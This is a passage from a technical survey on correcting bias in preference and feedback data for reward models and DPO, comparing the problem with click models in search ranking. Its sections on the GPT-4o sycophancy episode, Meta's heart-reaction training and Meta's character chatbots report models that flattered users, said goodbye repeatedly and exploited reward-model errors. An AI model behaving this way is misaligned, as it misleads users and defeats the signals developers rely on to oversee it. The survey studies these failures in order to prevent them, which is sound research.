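Random order leaves a small error. A win rate of 57.0% implies a lead of 0.28 instead of 0.30, and with a first-place bonus of 2 the implied lead would be only 0.13. The better answer still wins more than half the time however large the bonus is, so the ranking is right but the gaps shrink. Developers can restore the gaps by adding an order term to the model:

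$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(s_A-s_B+b\,z)$$

Here $z$ is 1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second, and $b$ is the first-place bonus. Because the order is random, it is unrelated to quality, so $b$ can be estimated directly from the comparisons. Randomising also has no downside for a labelling team, unlike shuffling live search results.

Models that act as judges have order effects too. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes their biases towards position, length and their own writing as well documented. Unlike a person, a model can judge the same pair twice without remembering its first verdict, so developers can show it both orders and combine the results. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) does this with one of its judges. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Nie, Guan and colleagues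 at Meta trained a reward model that reads both answers together, and placed the better one first or second at random so that the model could not learn to choose by position.

Order also matters when a language model ranks a longer list. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, put the relevant passage in each of the twenty positions in a model's input. Existing rerankers did worse when the passage came late, including one trained on shuffled data.

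Qiao and colleagues corrected this with inverse propensity scoring. For each of 3,000 queries, they shuffled the candidate passages ten times and recorded how often a reranker moved a passage from one position to another. They gave more weight to training pairs that involved rare moves, and rotated the passages in the training data. Across ten datasets, shuffling the input reduced the average NDCG of a similar uncorrected model from 51.6 to 49.8, on a scale of 0 to 100. The corrected model's average fell only from 52.4 to 52.0. As expected of a model that relies less on the original order, it did worse than some rivals when the relevant passage was already near the top.

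### Length and formatting

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites an earlier finding that raters chose the longer answer in 56–63% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. Longer answers may contain more useful detail, so this does not prove a bias toward length. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, tests for bias more directly. It starts with pairs of answers, one better than the other, both detailed and formatted with Markdown. A language model then rewrites each answer as detailed plain text and as a short version.

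The benchmark then mixes the styles to make three kinds of comparison. The better answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the worse answer has the more elaborate style in Hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on a public preference dataset. It scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, where it did worse than guessing.

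Public chatbot leaderboards handle length with a regression. AlpacaEval uses a model to compare chatbots' answers, and LMArena collects votes from visitors. Both adjust for length in roughly this way:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(s_A-s_B+\gamma(\ell_A-\ell_B)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the strength of a chatbot, $\ell$ is the length of its answer and $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of length. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval estimates how often a chatbot would win if the answers were equally long. LMArena's style control also adjusts for formatting, such as headings and lists. Suppose chatbot A wins 62% of comparisons, which implies a lead of 0.5, and the regression attributes an advantage of 0.6 to its longer answers. At equal length, A would trail by 0.1 and win 47.5% of comparisons.

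Correcting ratings for length works best when each chatbot's answers vary in length. If chatbot A's answers are always longer than chatbot B's, no comparison shows how the two would do at equal length, and the corrected result depends on the assumed relationship between length and ratings. Click models have the same problem when documents never change rank, but a search engine can move a document to a different rank without changing its content.

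A longer answer may add a step, evidence or a warning that the reader needs, or it may just add padding. Suppose that of the 0.6 advantage, 0.4 comes from useful detail and 0.2 from merely looking thorough. The regression removes all 0.6, and collecting more votes would not help, because the split can't be worked out from votes and lengths alone. This may be acceptable for a leaderboard, where readers can look at both the raw and adjusted rankings. But a reward model trained with the same adjustment could teach a chatbot to leave out things that readers need.

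Developers can also train a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length, whose sum predicts the rater's choice, and discard the length output after training. This resembles the two-tower click model, with length in place of position, but it has an extra weakness because an answer's text always reveals its length, whereas a document's text does not reveal its rank on the page. The quality output can therefore absorb the length effect, since moving any function of length from one output to the other leaves the predictions unchanged. Developers can prevent this by penalising correlation between the quality score and length, but the penalty is right only if better answers are, on average, no longer than worse ones.

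### Changing the training comparisons

Developers can also change the reward model's training data instead of its design. The simplest way is to drop suspicious comparisons. Nie and colleagues filtered out pairs with large differences in length or number of emojis, so that their reward model could not rely on either. This filtering assumes that what the model learns from similar-looking answers also applies to answers that look very different.

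Rewriting an answer so that only one feature changes comes closer to a controlled experiment. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to describe which features a reward model favours, and tested each description with two rewrites. If the description was right, adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. After training, 38–48% of the descriptions passed both tests, depending on the models involved. Many plausible explanations of a reward model's scores are therefore wrong.

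He and colleagues then picked features that seemed unrelated to quality and added them to answers people had rejected. They left the preferred answers alone, checked that these were still better, and fine-tuned the reward model on the new pairs. They report that the reward model became harder to exploit and largely kept its general accuracy. The method depends on rewrites that change only the intended feature. Because the rewrites add the feature only to rejected answers, a reward model could also learn to penalise it even where it is harmless.

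Wang, Donoway and Murfet kept every comparison but changed how much each one counted in training. They estimated how much each comparison affected the reward model's errors on the three RM-Bench splits. They then gave more weight to comparisons that pushed the model towards doing better on Hard and worse on Easy, and retrained the model. A second version set separate targets for subjects such as code and mathematics.

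| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Targets for the three splits | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Targets for each split and subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard fell from 45 to 17 percentage points, so the reward model relied much less on style. Its accuracy on Normal hardly changed, which suggests that it became no better at judging quality. Most of the drop on Easy is expected, because style used to help there. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, because RM-Bench determined the weights. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly in one version and by about four points in the other.

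The first version also did much worse on sensitive questions that a chatbot should answer. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs and confirmed the cause by removing those pairs. This would have been harder if they had changed the model directly. The same weights reduced the bias in smaller and larger Gemma models and partly reduced it in a Llama model.

Flattery and faulty reasoning are harder to measure than length. Horter and colleagues asked a language model to estimate the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias, such as the sunk cost fallacy, had influenced a rater's choice. They then multiplied the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model by a weight $w$:

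$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(w(s_1-s_2)\big),\qquad w=\sigma\big(k(\theta-D)\big)$$

The threshold $\theta$ sets where the weight starts to fall steeply, and $k$ sets how steeply. With $k=10$ and $\theta=0.5$, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a weight of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05. At a weight of 0.05, even a score lead of 1 gives a predicted win probability of only 51%, so the comparison has little influence on the scores. The judge assesses the rater's choice rather than the question, so a rater who avoids a common trap keeps full weight.

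To test this, Horter and colleagues took questions with known best answers and simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with the weights preferred unbiased answers more often than models trained without them. The judge was consistently wrong about some biases, which the researchers identified using twenty labelled examples of each bias. They then reversed the judge's verdicts on those biases. Labelling is straightforward when a question has a right answer, but distinguishing flattery from kindness would be harder, and a model judge may rate flattery as highly as the raters do.

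### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company believed that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably made this worse, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

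OpenAI's tests did not detect the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a bias towards agreeable answers could raise both the training reward and the test results. Assigning users to models at random makes the comparison fair, but it does not remove a bias that all the users share.

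OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy at the time. The company said it would add one and treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would reduce the reward for flattery only when users later regret it.

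### Training on heart reactions

In a more controlled study of user feedback, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta researchers used the heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. They chose hearts partly because users who left them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day answers that a new user marked with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

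Only about 0.1% of answers received a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict which answers would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when Meta tried that version on users. However, the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

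Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The helpfulness and safety rewards had the same weights in all three versions, but the weight on hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
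| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is statistically clear but amounts to only about 280 more hearts per million answers. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts.

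The side effects came from how people use hearts. Users often add one as they finish a conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users also seldom reward refusals, even correct ones. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped little, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward.

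Han and colleagues made sure that the heart reward was only weakly correlated with length, and answer length changed by no more than 2%. The chatbot instead became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Controlling for length did not stop training from exploiting other features, which is expected when developers correct content biases one at a time. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should discourage the chatbot from saying goodbye in the middle of a conversation.

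### Reactions in Meta's character chatbots

Nie and colleagues describe a longer effort at Meta that covered fifteen versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The aim was to increase engagement, measured by how many people used the characters (breadth) and how much they used them (depth). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the previous model in week-long trials, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

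The main reward came from paid annotators' comparisons. The team also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including whether they gave a thumbs-up or continued the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions for these two signals agreed well with the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. But the team found four biases that made such predictions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

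| Source of bias | How users behave | What a model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | They ignore a useful clarifying question and reward the final answer | To prefer long answers to questions |
| Endings | They give a thumbs-up as they leave, when thanks and good wishes are common | To prefer flattery and farewells |
| Type of conversation | They react at different rates to, say, romantic role-play and image generation | To recognise the type of conversation instead of judging the answer |
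| Earlier turns | They react to how the whole conversation has gone | To score the user's mood instead of the latest answer |

The last two biases matter less when raters compare two answers to the same prompt. Both answers share the same topic and history, so anything that adds equally to both scores cancels. A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, so a model trained to predict it has no second score to cancel these biases. This is a good reason to prefer comparisons, even though reactions are much cheaper to collect.

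The reward model trained on user conversations scored Version 12's answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, but the one trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. In the live trial, breadth of use was flat and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

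Nie and colleagues cited this failure and the four biases as reasons not to optimise user signals directly. They used the predictions for thumbs-up and continuation only as extra scores when choosing which sampled answers to include in supervised fine-tuning. This limits the harm, because the signals can only affect the choice among answers that a model has already written.

Another of their experiments shows that correcting the reward model may not be enough. The researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so extra emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the conversation histories used as prompts, because a language model tends to imitate the style of earlier turns. They began cleaning the prompts as well. A search ranker cannot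 copy a style this way because it does not write the documents it ranks.

### Correcting for who reacts

Propensity correction is one possible way to deal with missing reactions. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who copies an answer if and only if she likes it and is inclined to act. This is the examination hypothesis for clicks, with the inclination to act in place of examination. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy good small talk, so the propensity to act varies with the kind of request.

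Inverse propensity scoring could ignore unclicked search results, but a reward model that predicts satisfaction also needs examples of dissatisfaction, and a missing reaction doesn't reliably indicate dissatisfaction. ImplicitRM, a method from Wang, Yang and colleagues, estimates the probability that a user likes an answer and the probability that the user would react to an answer they like. It uses these to estimate how likely a silent user is to be satisfied. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.25, the user is silent 80% of the time, and silent but satisfied 60% of the time. ImplicitRM therefore treats an answer that gets no reaction as 75% likely to be positive, whereas a simpler method would count it as negative.

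The researchers tested this on three public datasets with known ratings, hiding most of the positive labels to simulate users who do not react. The table shows the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
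| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain propensity scoring made little difference on two datasets and worsened results on the third, while ImplicitRM did better on all three. A language model trained with ImplicitRM's rewards also scored higher on the HarmBench safety test, at 0.93 compared with 0.84 for one trained with the simplest method.

Real logs may be less favourable. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, but the logs record only how often users react. A reaction rate of 20% could mean that 80% of users like an answer and a quarter of those copy it, or that 40% like it and half of those copy it. Both factors depend on the same prompt and answer, so developers can't change one alone, as search engines can by moving a document to another rank.

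Morandi and Viswanathan, at Cisco, faced the same obstacle in the simpler task of using thumbs ratings to estimate what share of a chatbot's answers are satisfactory. They used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored every answer, and counted 62.5% as satisfactory. They then simulated users who reacted at different rates on different topics, and more often when dissatisfied. The table gives the error of each estimate in percentage points.

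| Largest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied users' reaction rates | No correction | Inverse weighting by topic | Model with assumed reaction rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Inverse weighting was almost exact when only the topic affected who reacted. It left most of the error when satisfaction also affected who reacted, because the weights correct only for differences between topics, not between satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic.

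Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 50 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down. If users react 10% of the time whether or not they are satisfied, they were satisfied in 500 conversations. If they react 25% of the time when dissatisfied and 6.25% of the time when satisfied, they were satisfied in 800. Both cases produce the same counts, so it is impossible to tell from the counts alone which is true.

The most accurate method under strong bias relied on outside assumptions that about 7% of satisfied users react and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to react. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in all 50 repeated simulations, but they were typically about 40 percentage points wide. When there was no such bias, the assumptions made the estimate worse than the uncorrected average. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can read the necessary rates from their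 dashboards. But a dashboard shows only the counts of thumbs up and thumbs down, and the example above shows that the same counts can come from very different rates.

Both studies simulated their feedback, and no one appears to have published a similar test on a deployed chatbot's logs. The disappointing results on Baidu's click data are a reason to run one. A company could measure how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond by having people rate a random sample of conversations, including those in which the user never reacted. Researchers can similarly measure how often search users look at each rank by randomly swapping results. The conversation ratings would not remove any bias that raters share with users, such as a liking for flattery.

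## Choosing which responses to compare

Correcting ratings helps only with responses that someone has already compared. The developer must also choose which responses to compare, because a language model can write far more than anyone could rate. Retrieval researchers faced a similar choice when they trained search models on collections of millions of documents. They found that a model learns most from irrelevant documents that it scores almost as high as relevant ones, provided those documents really are irrelevant.

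Language-model developers now follow a similar routine of sampling responses from the current model, scoring them and retraining. The evidence that rejected responses should be as hard as possible is weaker for language models, and one large experiment suggests the opposite. Old responses are also harder to reuse than old clicks, because the weights that would correct for their age vary enormously for long texts.

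### Hard negatives in search

A dense retriever converts the query and each document into vectors and scores each document by the dot product of its vector and the query's. To train it, developers need relevant documents, called positives, and irrelevant ones, called negatives. Almost the whole collection is irrelevant to any one query, so developers have to sample the negatives.

Random negatives soon stop teaching the model anything. With the pairwise logistic loss, the size of the gradient with respect to the score difference is

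$$\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial (s^+-s^-)}\Big(-\log\sigma(s^+-s^-)\Big)\right|=\sigma(s^--s^+)$$

If the right passage scores 1 point higher than the passage it is compared with, the gradient is 0.27. If it scores 8 points higher, as it might against a passage on an unrelated subject, the gradient is 0.0003. Suppose 100 of 8.8 million passages are hard to tell from the right one. A random batch of 500 would include one of them about once in 176 batches.

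In *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured what share of training negatives were among the 100 wrong documents that the retriever scored highest. The share was zero for random negatives and 15% for negatives taken from BM25's results. Their method, ANCE, uses the retriever being trained to search the whole collection and draws negatives from the top 200 results. These results go out of date as the retriever learns, so a second process keeps re-encoding the collection and refreshing the index. One pass took about ten hours, so the negatives always came from an earlier version of the retriever.

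The table gives the mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO, a dataset of questions from Bing. This metric is the average across questions of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten.

| Source of negatives | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.261 |
| BM25 | 0.299 |
| BM25 and random | 0.311 |
| ANCE | 0.330 |

Hard negatives can hurt training when they are relevant passages that nobody labelled. MS MARCO has only about 1.1 labelled passages per question. Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, examined the top unlabelled passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% were relevant. Training on these false negatives makes the retriever rank good answers lower. When they added unfiltered hard negatives, their retriever's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.333 to 0.260. They then filtered the negatives with a slower, more accurate model,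 keeping only passages it classified as irrelevant with high confidence, and the score rose to 0.364.

*Condenser* (2021), by contrast, reports that unfiltered hard negatives improved its results, and suggests that a better retriever finds better negatives. ANCE also worked without a filter, perhaps because it samples from the top 200 results, where relevant passages are rarer than at the very top. A survey, *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), describes SimANS, which samples negatives ranked near the positive. These are neither too easy nor too hard, and are less likely to be relevant.

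### Sampling from the current policy

The counterpart for language models is iterative DPO. In each round, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer trains the policy on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses. The new policy writes the responses for the next round. There is no index to refresh, because the policy produces new candidates on demand. In Jin and colleagues' version, LARPO, the policy that wrote the latest responses also becomes the new reference policy. This limits how far the policy moves in one round but not how far it moves in total.

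The retrieval argument for hard negatives does not transfer directly to DPO. Once a retriever has learned to give unrelated documents low scores, training on more of them barely changes it. DPO starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every implicit score is zero, even for gibberish that the policy would almost never write. A pair whose rejected response is gibberish therefore starts with a lead of 0 and a gradient factor of 0.5, the same as any other pair. The pair loses influence only after training has separated the two responses, so experiments are needed to determine how much hard negatives help in DPO.

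Jin and colleagues ran an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for three rounds, always using a correct answer as the preferred response and varying the rejected one. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a lower temperature produces more typical responses.

| Difficulty | Rejected response |
|---|---|
| Easiest | A response to an unrelated prompt from another dataset |
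| Easy | A response to a different mathematics problem |
| Hard | A wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at temperature 1 |
| Hardest | A wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at temperature 0.7 |

The harder the rejected responses, the more problems the final model solved. Mathematical answers can be checked, so correct responses wrongly labelled as rejected were unlikely to interfere. For chat, where a reward model had to judge the responses, lowering the temperature helped only down to about 1 for one model and 0.9 for another. Below that, the responses were so alike that the preferred and rejected ones were hard to distinguish, and performance fell.

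Longer candidate lists also helped. Jin and colleagues sampled between four and ten responses per prompt and trained the model to prefer the best to all the others. Results improved with each increase in list length, but by less each time.

They also tested whether to keep responses from earlier rounds. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote two responses per prompt in each of three rounds, and they trained on the best and worst responses in the pool. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 70B as the judge.

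| Responses in the pool | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 48.38% | 47.03% |
| Current round | 66.56% | 55.06% |
| Current and previous round | 70.92% | 55.62% |
| All rounds so far | 72.50% | 56.02% |

Keeping every response raised the win rate by six points, but the length-controlled rate by only one, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers. The pool also grew from two responses to six by the third round. Six new responses might have worked equally well, but the experiment didn't test this. The win rate also depends on the judge. For the model trained only on current responses, it was 54.60% with GPT-4 as the judge, twelve points lower than with Llama.

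### How far apart the two responses should be

Developers often sample several responses to a prompt and pair the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that performance with this method fluctuated or fell as they increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200.

To find out why, they took 200 responses to each prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean reward and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair. The best rejected response was usually the one two standard deviations below the mean, rather than the worst. Pairing it with a preferred response two standard deviations above the mean gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about three points above the usual method.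 Moving the rejected response up to one standard deviation above the mean, close to the preferred one, cut the win rate to 34.63%.

Training on the best and worst responses produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as possible overfitting. They recommend using the best of all the samples as the preferred response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. With this method, performance rose with the number of samples, up to a point. They describe the worst of five as an approximation of a response whose reward is two standard deviations below the mean. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below, so the rejected response's exact position may matter less than avoiding the very worst response.

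*AIR* (2025) also favours moderate gaps, of two or three points on its scoring scale, but it found large gaps more harmful than small ones. On average, moderate gaps beat large ones by 5.42 points and small ones by only 1.29. As in retrieval, small gaps are a problem because the rejected response may be a false negative. If a reward model gives two responses nearly the same score, its errors may determine which one is rejected.

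The recipe in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, guards against this. The developers sampled four responses per prompt, had another model score them, and paired the best with the worst. For helpfulness data, they kept a pair only if the best scored above 6 and led by at least 2. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. The minimum gap serves the same purpose as the filter in RocketQA.

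Some simple mathematics shows what the choice of responses does to DPO. Suppose preferred responses come from a distribution $p_w$ and rejected ones from $p_l$. Given a pair $y_1,y_2$, the odds that $y_1$ was the preferred one are $p_w(y_1)p_l(y_2)$ to $p_w(y_2)p_l(y_1)$. DPO fits the log of these odds with a difference in implicit scores, so with unlimited data it converges to

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_w(y\mid x)}{p_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

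If $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the trained policy matches $p_w$, the distribution of preferred responses, so its responses are no better than those. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses this case to argue that the quality of the preferred responses limits how good the policy can become, and that the choice of rejected response often matters less. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that extra samples help when they improve the preferred response.

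*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) works in the other direction. It assumes that the preferred responses come from the reference policy, and asks which rejected responses would lead DPO to a target policy $\pi^*$. Solving the formula gives

$$p_l(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a response that the target policy produces ten times as often as the reference policy should appear among the rejected ones at 79% of its usual rate, before rescaling. The ideal rejected responses are therefore close to ordinary samples, with bad ones slightly overrepresented. Nobody knows $\pi^*$ in advance, so this can guide the choice of responses but can't be followed exactly.

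### Rejected responses from smaller models

The strongest evidence against using the hardest rejected responses comes from *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* by Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code and solve mathematics problems. A stronger teacher model supplied the preferred answers. The rejected answers were all wrong and came from either the model being trained or a smaller one.

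Models of every size did better with wrong answers from smaller models than with their own. The share of the 14-billion-parameter model's sampled programs that passed their tests rose from 59.73% to 63.28% when the researchers replaced its own wrong answers with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The smaller models' answers also took between 2 and 108 times less compute to generate.

To separate difficulty from the identity of the model, Cai and colleagues had each source write eight answers per prompt, and chose wrong answers to which the reference policy assigned either high or low probability. They matched the answers on length and share of tests passed. In the clearest case, low-probability wrong answers led to a score of 63.14%, compared with 61.88% for high-probability ones.

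Their explanation is that a near miss shares too much with the right answer. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number differs from the right answer in the one respect that matters. A program that returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, fails only when every number is negative. Lowering the probability of this second program also discourages the model from taking the maximum, which is the correct idea.

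Rejected answers still have to resemble the task. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, gibberish of the same length added little beyond further training on the preferred answers alone. Wrong programs written for other prompts worked better than gibberish, even with their tokens shuffled. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that models learn least from unrelated responses. The two teams disagree about whether models learn more from likely mistakes than from unlikely ones. Cai and colleagues tested more models and controlled more of the differences, but their results come from a single round of training on a teacher's answers and may not hold when the policy writes both responses. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models learned superficial shortcuts from safety training on pairs whose responses came from different models.

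### Online and offline DPO

Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, while online or iterative DPO collects new ones as the policy changes. Jin and colleagues compared the two and found mixed results. Both methods used UltraFeedback prompts and the same reward model. MixEval-Hard is a benchmark of difficult questions scored from 0 to 1.

| Starting model | Length-controlled win rate, offline | Length-controlled win rate, iterative | MixEval-Hard, offline | MixEval-Hard, iterative |
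|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | 15.1% | 18.9% | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 20.4% | 0.355 | 0.389 |

Another team had trained the offline models, so the comparison involved more differences than the timing of the data. The iterative version also sampled only two responses per prompt, which often leaves little difference in quality between them. New responses don't guarantee better pairs. *AIR* got its best results by pairing one response from the current policy with one from elsewhere. Cai and colleagues cite a study in which the effect of mixing the two sources depended on the task.

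### Reusing old responses

Offline DPO can use old pairs without knowing how likely the old policy was to write them. But it doesn't correct for their age, so it may spend effort on mistakes that the current policy no longer makes. In principle, a developer could correct old data as search engines correct clicks, by weighting each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the new policy $\pi$ and the old policy $\pi_0$. This is called importance weighting:

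$$w(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. The average of $w$ times the reward over old responses is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's average reward. As with clicks, this requires every response that the new policy might write to have had some chance of appearing. A language model gives every text some probability, but developers often restrict sampling. The LLM-jp-4 team, for instance, sampled each token only from the most likely ones that together made up 95% of the probability. Responses containing a token outside that set could not appear, so weighting cannot correct for their absence.

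Search engines often have to estimate propensities, but developers can compute both probabilities exactly. However, a response's weight is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens, so small changes compound. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If each becomes 5% less likely, it is about 0.00004. A few responses can therefore dominate the average.

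The average squared weight is roughly the number of old responses needed to match the precision of one new response. The table assumes that the tokens' log ratios are independent and normally distributed.

| Typical change per token | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 2,981 |

A 200-token response under the largest change provides almost no evidence about the new policy, although the KL divergence between the two policies is only 4. Clipping the weights at 10 reduces the average squared weight from 2,981 to about 2.2, but it also reduces the average weight, which should be 1, to 0.40. The missing 60% comes from the responses whose probability increases by the largest factor under the new policy, so the estimate largely misses what the new policy does differently, even with more data.

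### Safe counterfactual learning to rank

Rankings have the same problem when researchers weight whole lists, because there are 1.9 million ways to fill five positions from 20 documents. Counterfactual learning to rank, which trains rankers on logs from an older ranker, avoids this problem by weighting each document separately. This works because the value of a ranking is a sum over its documents, so all that matters is each document's exposure, the chance that a user looks at it. The same method doesn't work for text, because the quality of a text is not the sum of the qualities of its tokens.

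Gupta uses exposure to limit how far a new ranker may depart from the old one. Let $e(d)$ and $e_0(d)$ be document $d$'s shares of the total exposure under the new and old rankers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true performance $U$ satisfies

$$U\ge \hat U_{\mathrm{IPS}}-\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,\frac{Z}{N}\,D}-c_N,\qquad D=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\sum_d e_0(d)\left(\frac{e(d)}{e_0(d)}\right)^2\right]$$

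Here $N$ is the number of logged searches, $Z$ is the average number of results users look at, and $c_N$ does not depend on the new ranker. $D$ is the average squared weight from the previous table, computed for exposure instead of whole responses. Training maximises the right-hand side.

Suppose two documents had 80% and 20% of the exposure, and a new ranker would give them 50% each. Then $D=0.25/0.8+0.25/0.2=1.56$, compared with 1 for no change. With $Z=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the extra penalty is 0.11 after 100 searches and 0.011 after 10,000. The new ranker is worth adopting only if its estimated improvement is at least that large, so the selected ranker stays close to the old one until there is enough evidence for a change.

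Gupta tested the method with simulated clicks on a Microsoft dataset. Ordinary inverse propensity scoring needed about 10,000 searches to match the old ranker, while the safe method needed about 350. After 400 searches, the ordinary method had an NDCG score of 0.389 and the safe method 0.434, compared with 0.435 for the old ranker. After a billion searches, the ordinary method scored 0.481 and the safe method 0.480, so the early caution barely reduced the final score. A similar penalty based on whole rankings did not provide the same early protection, partly because Gupta had to estimate the probabilities of those rankings from the logs.

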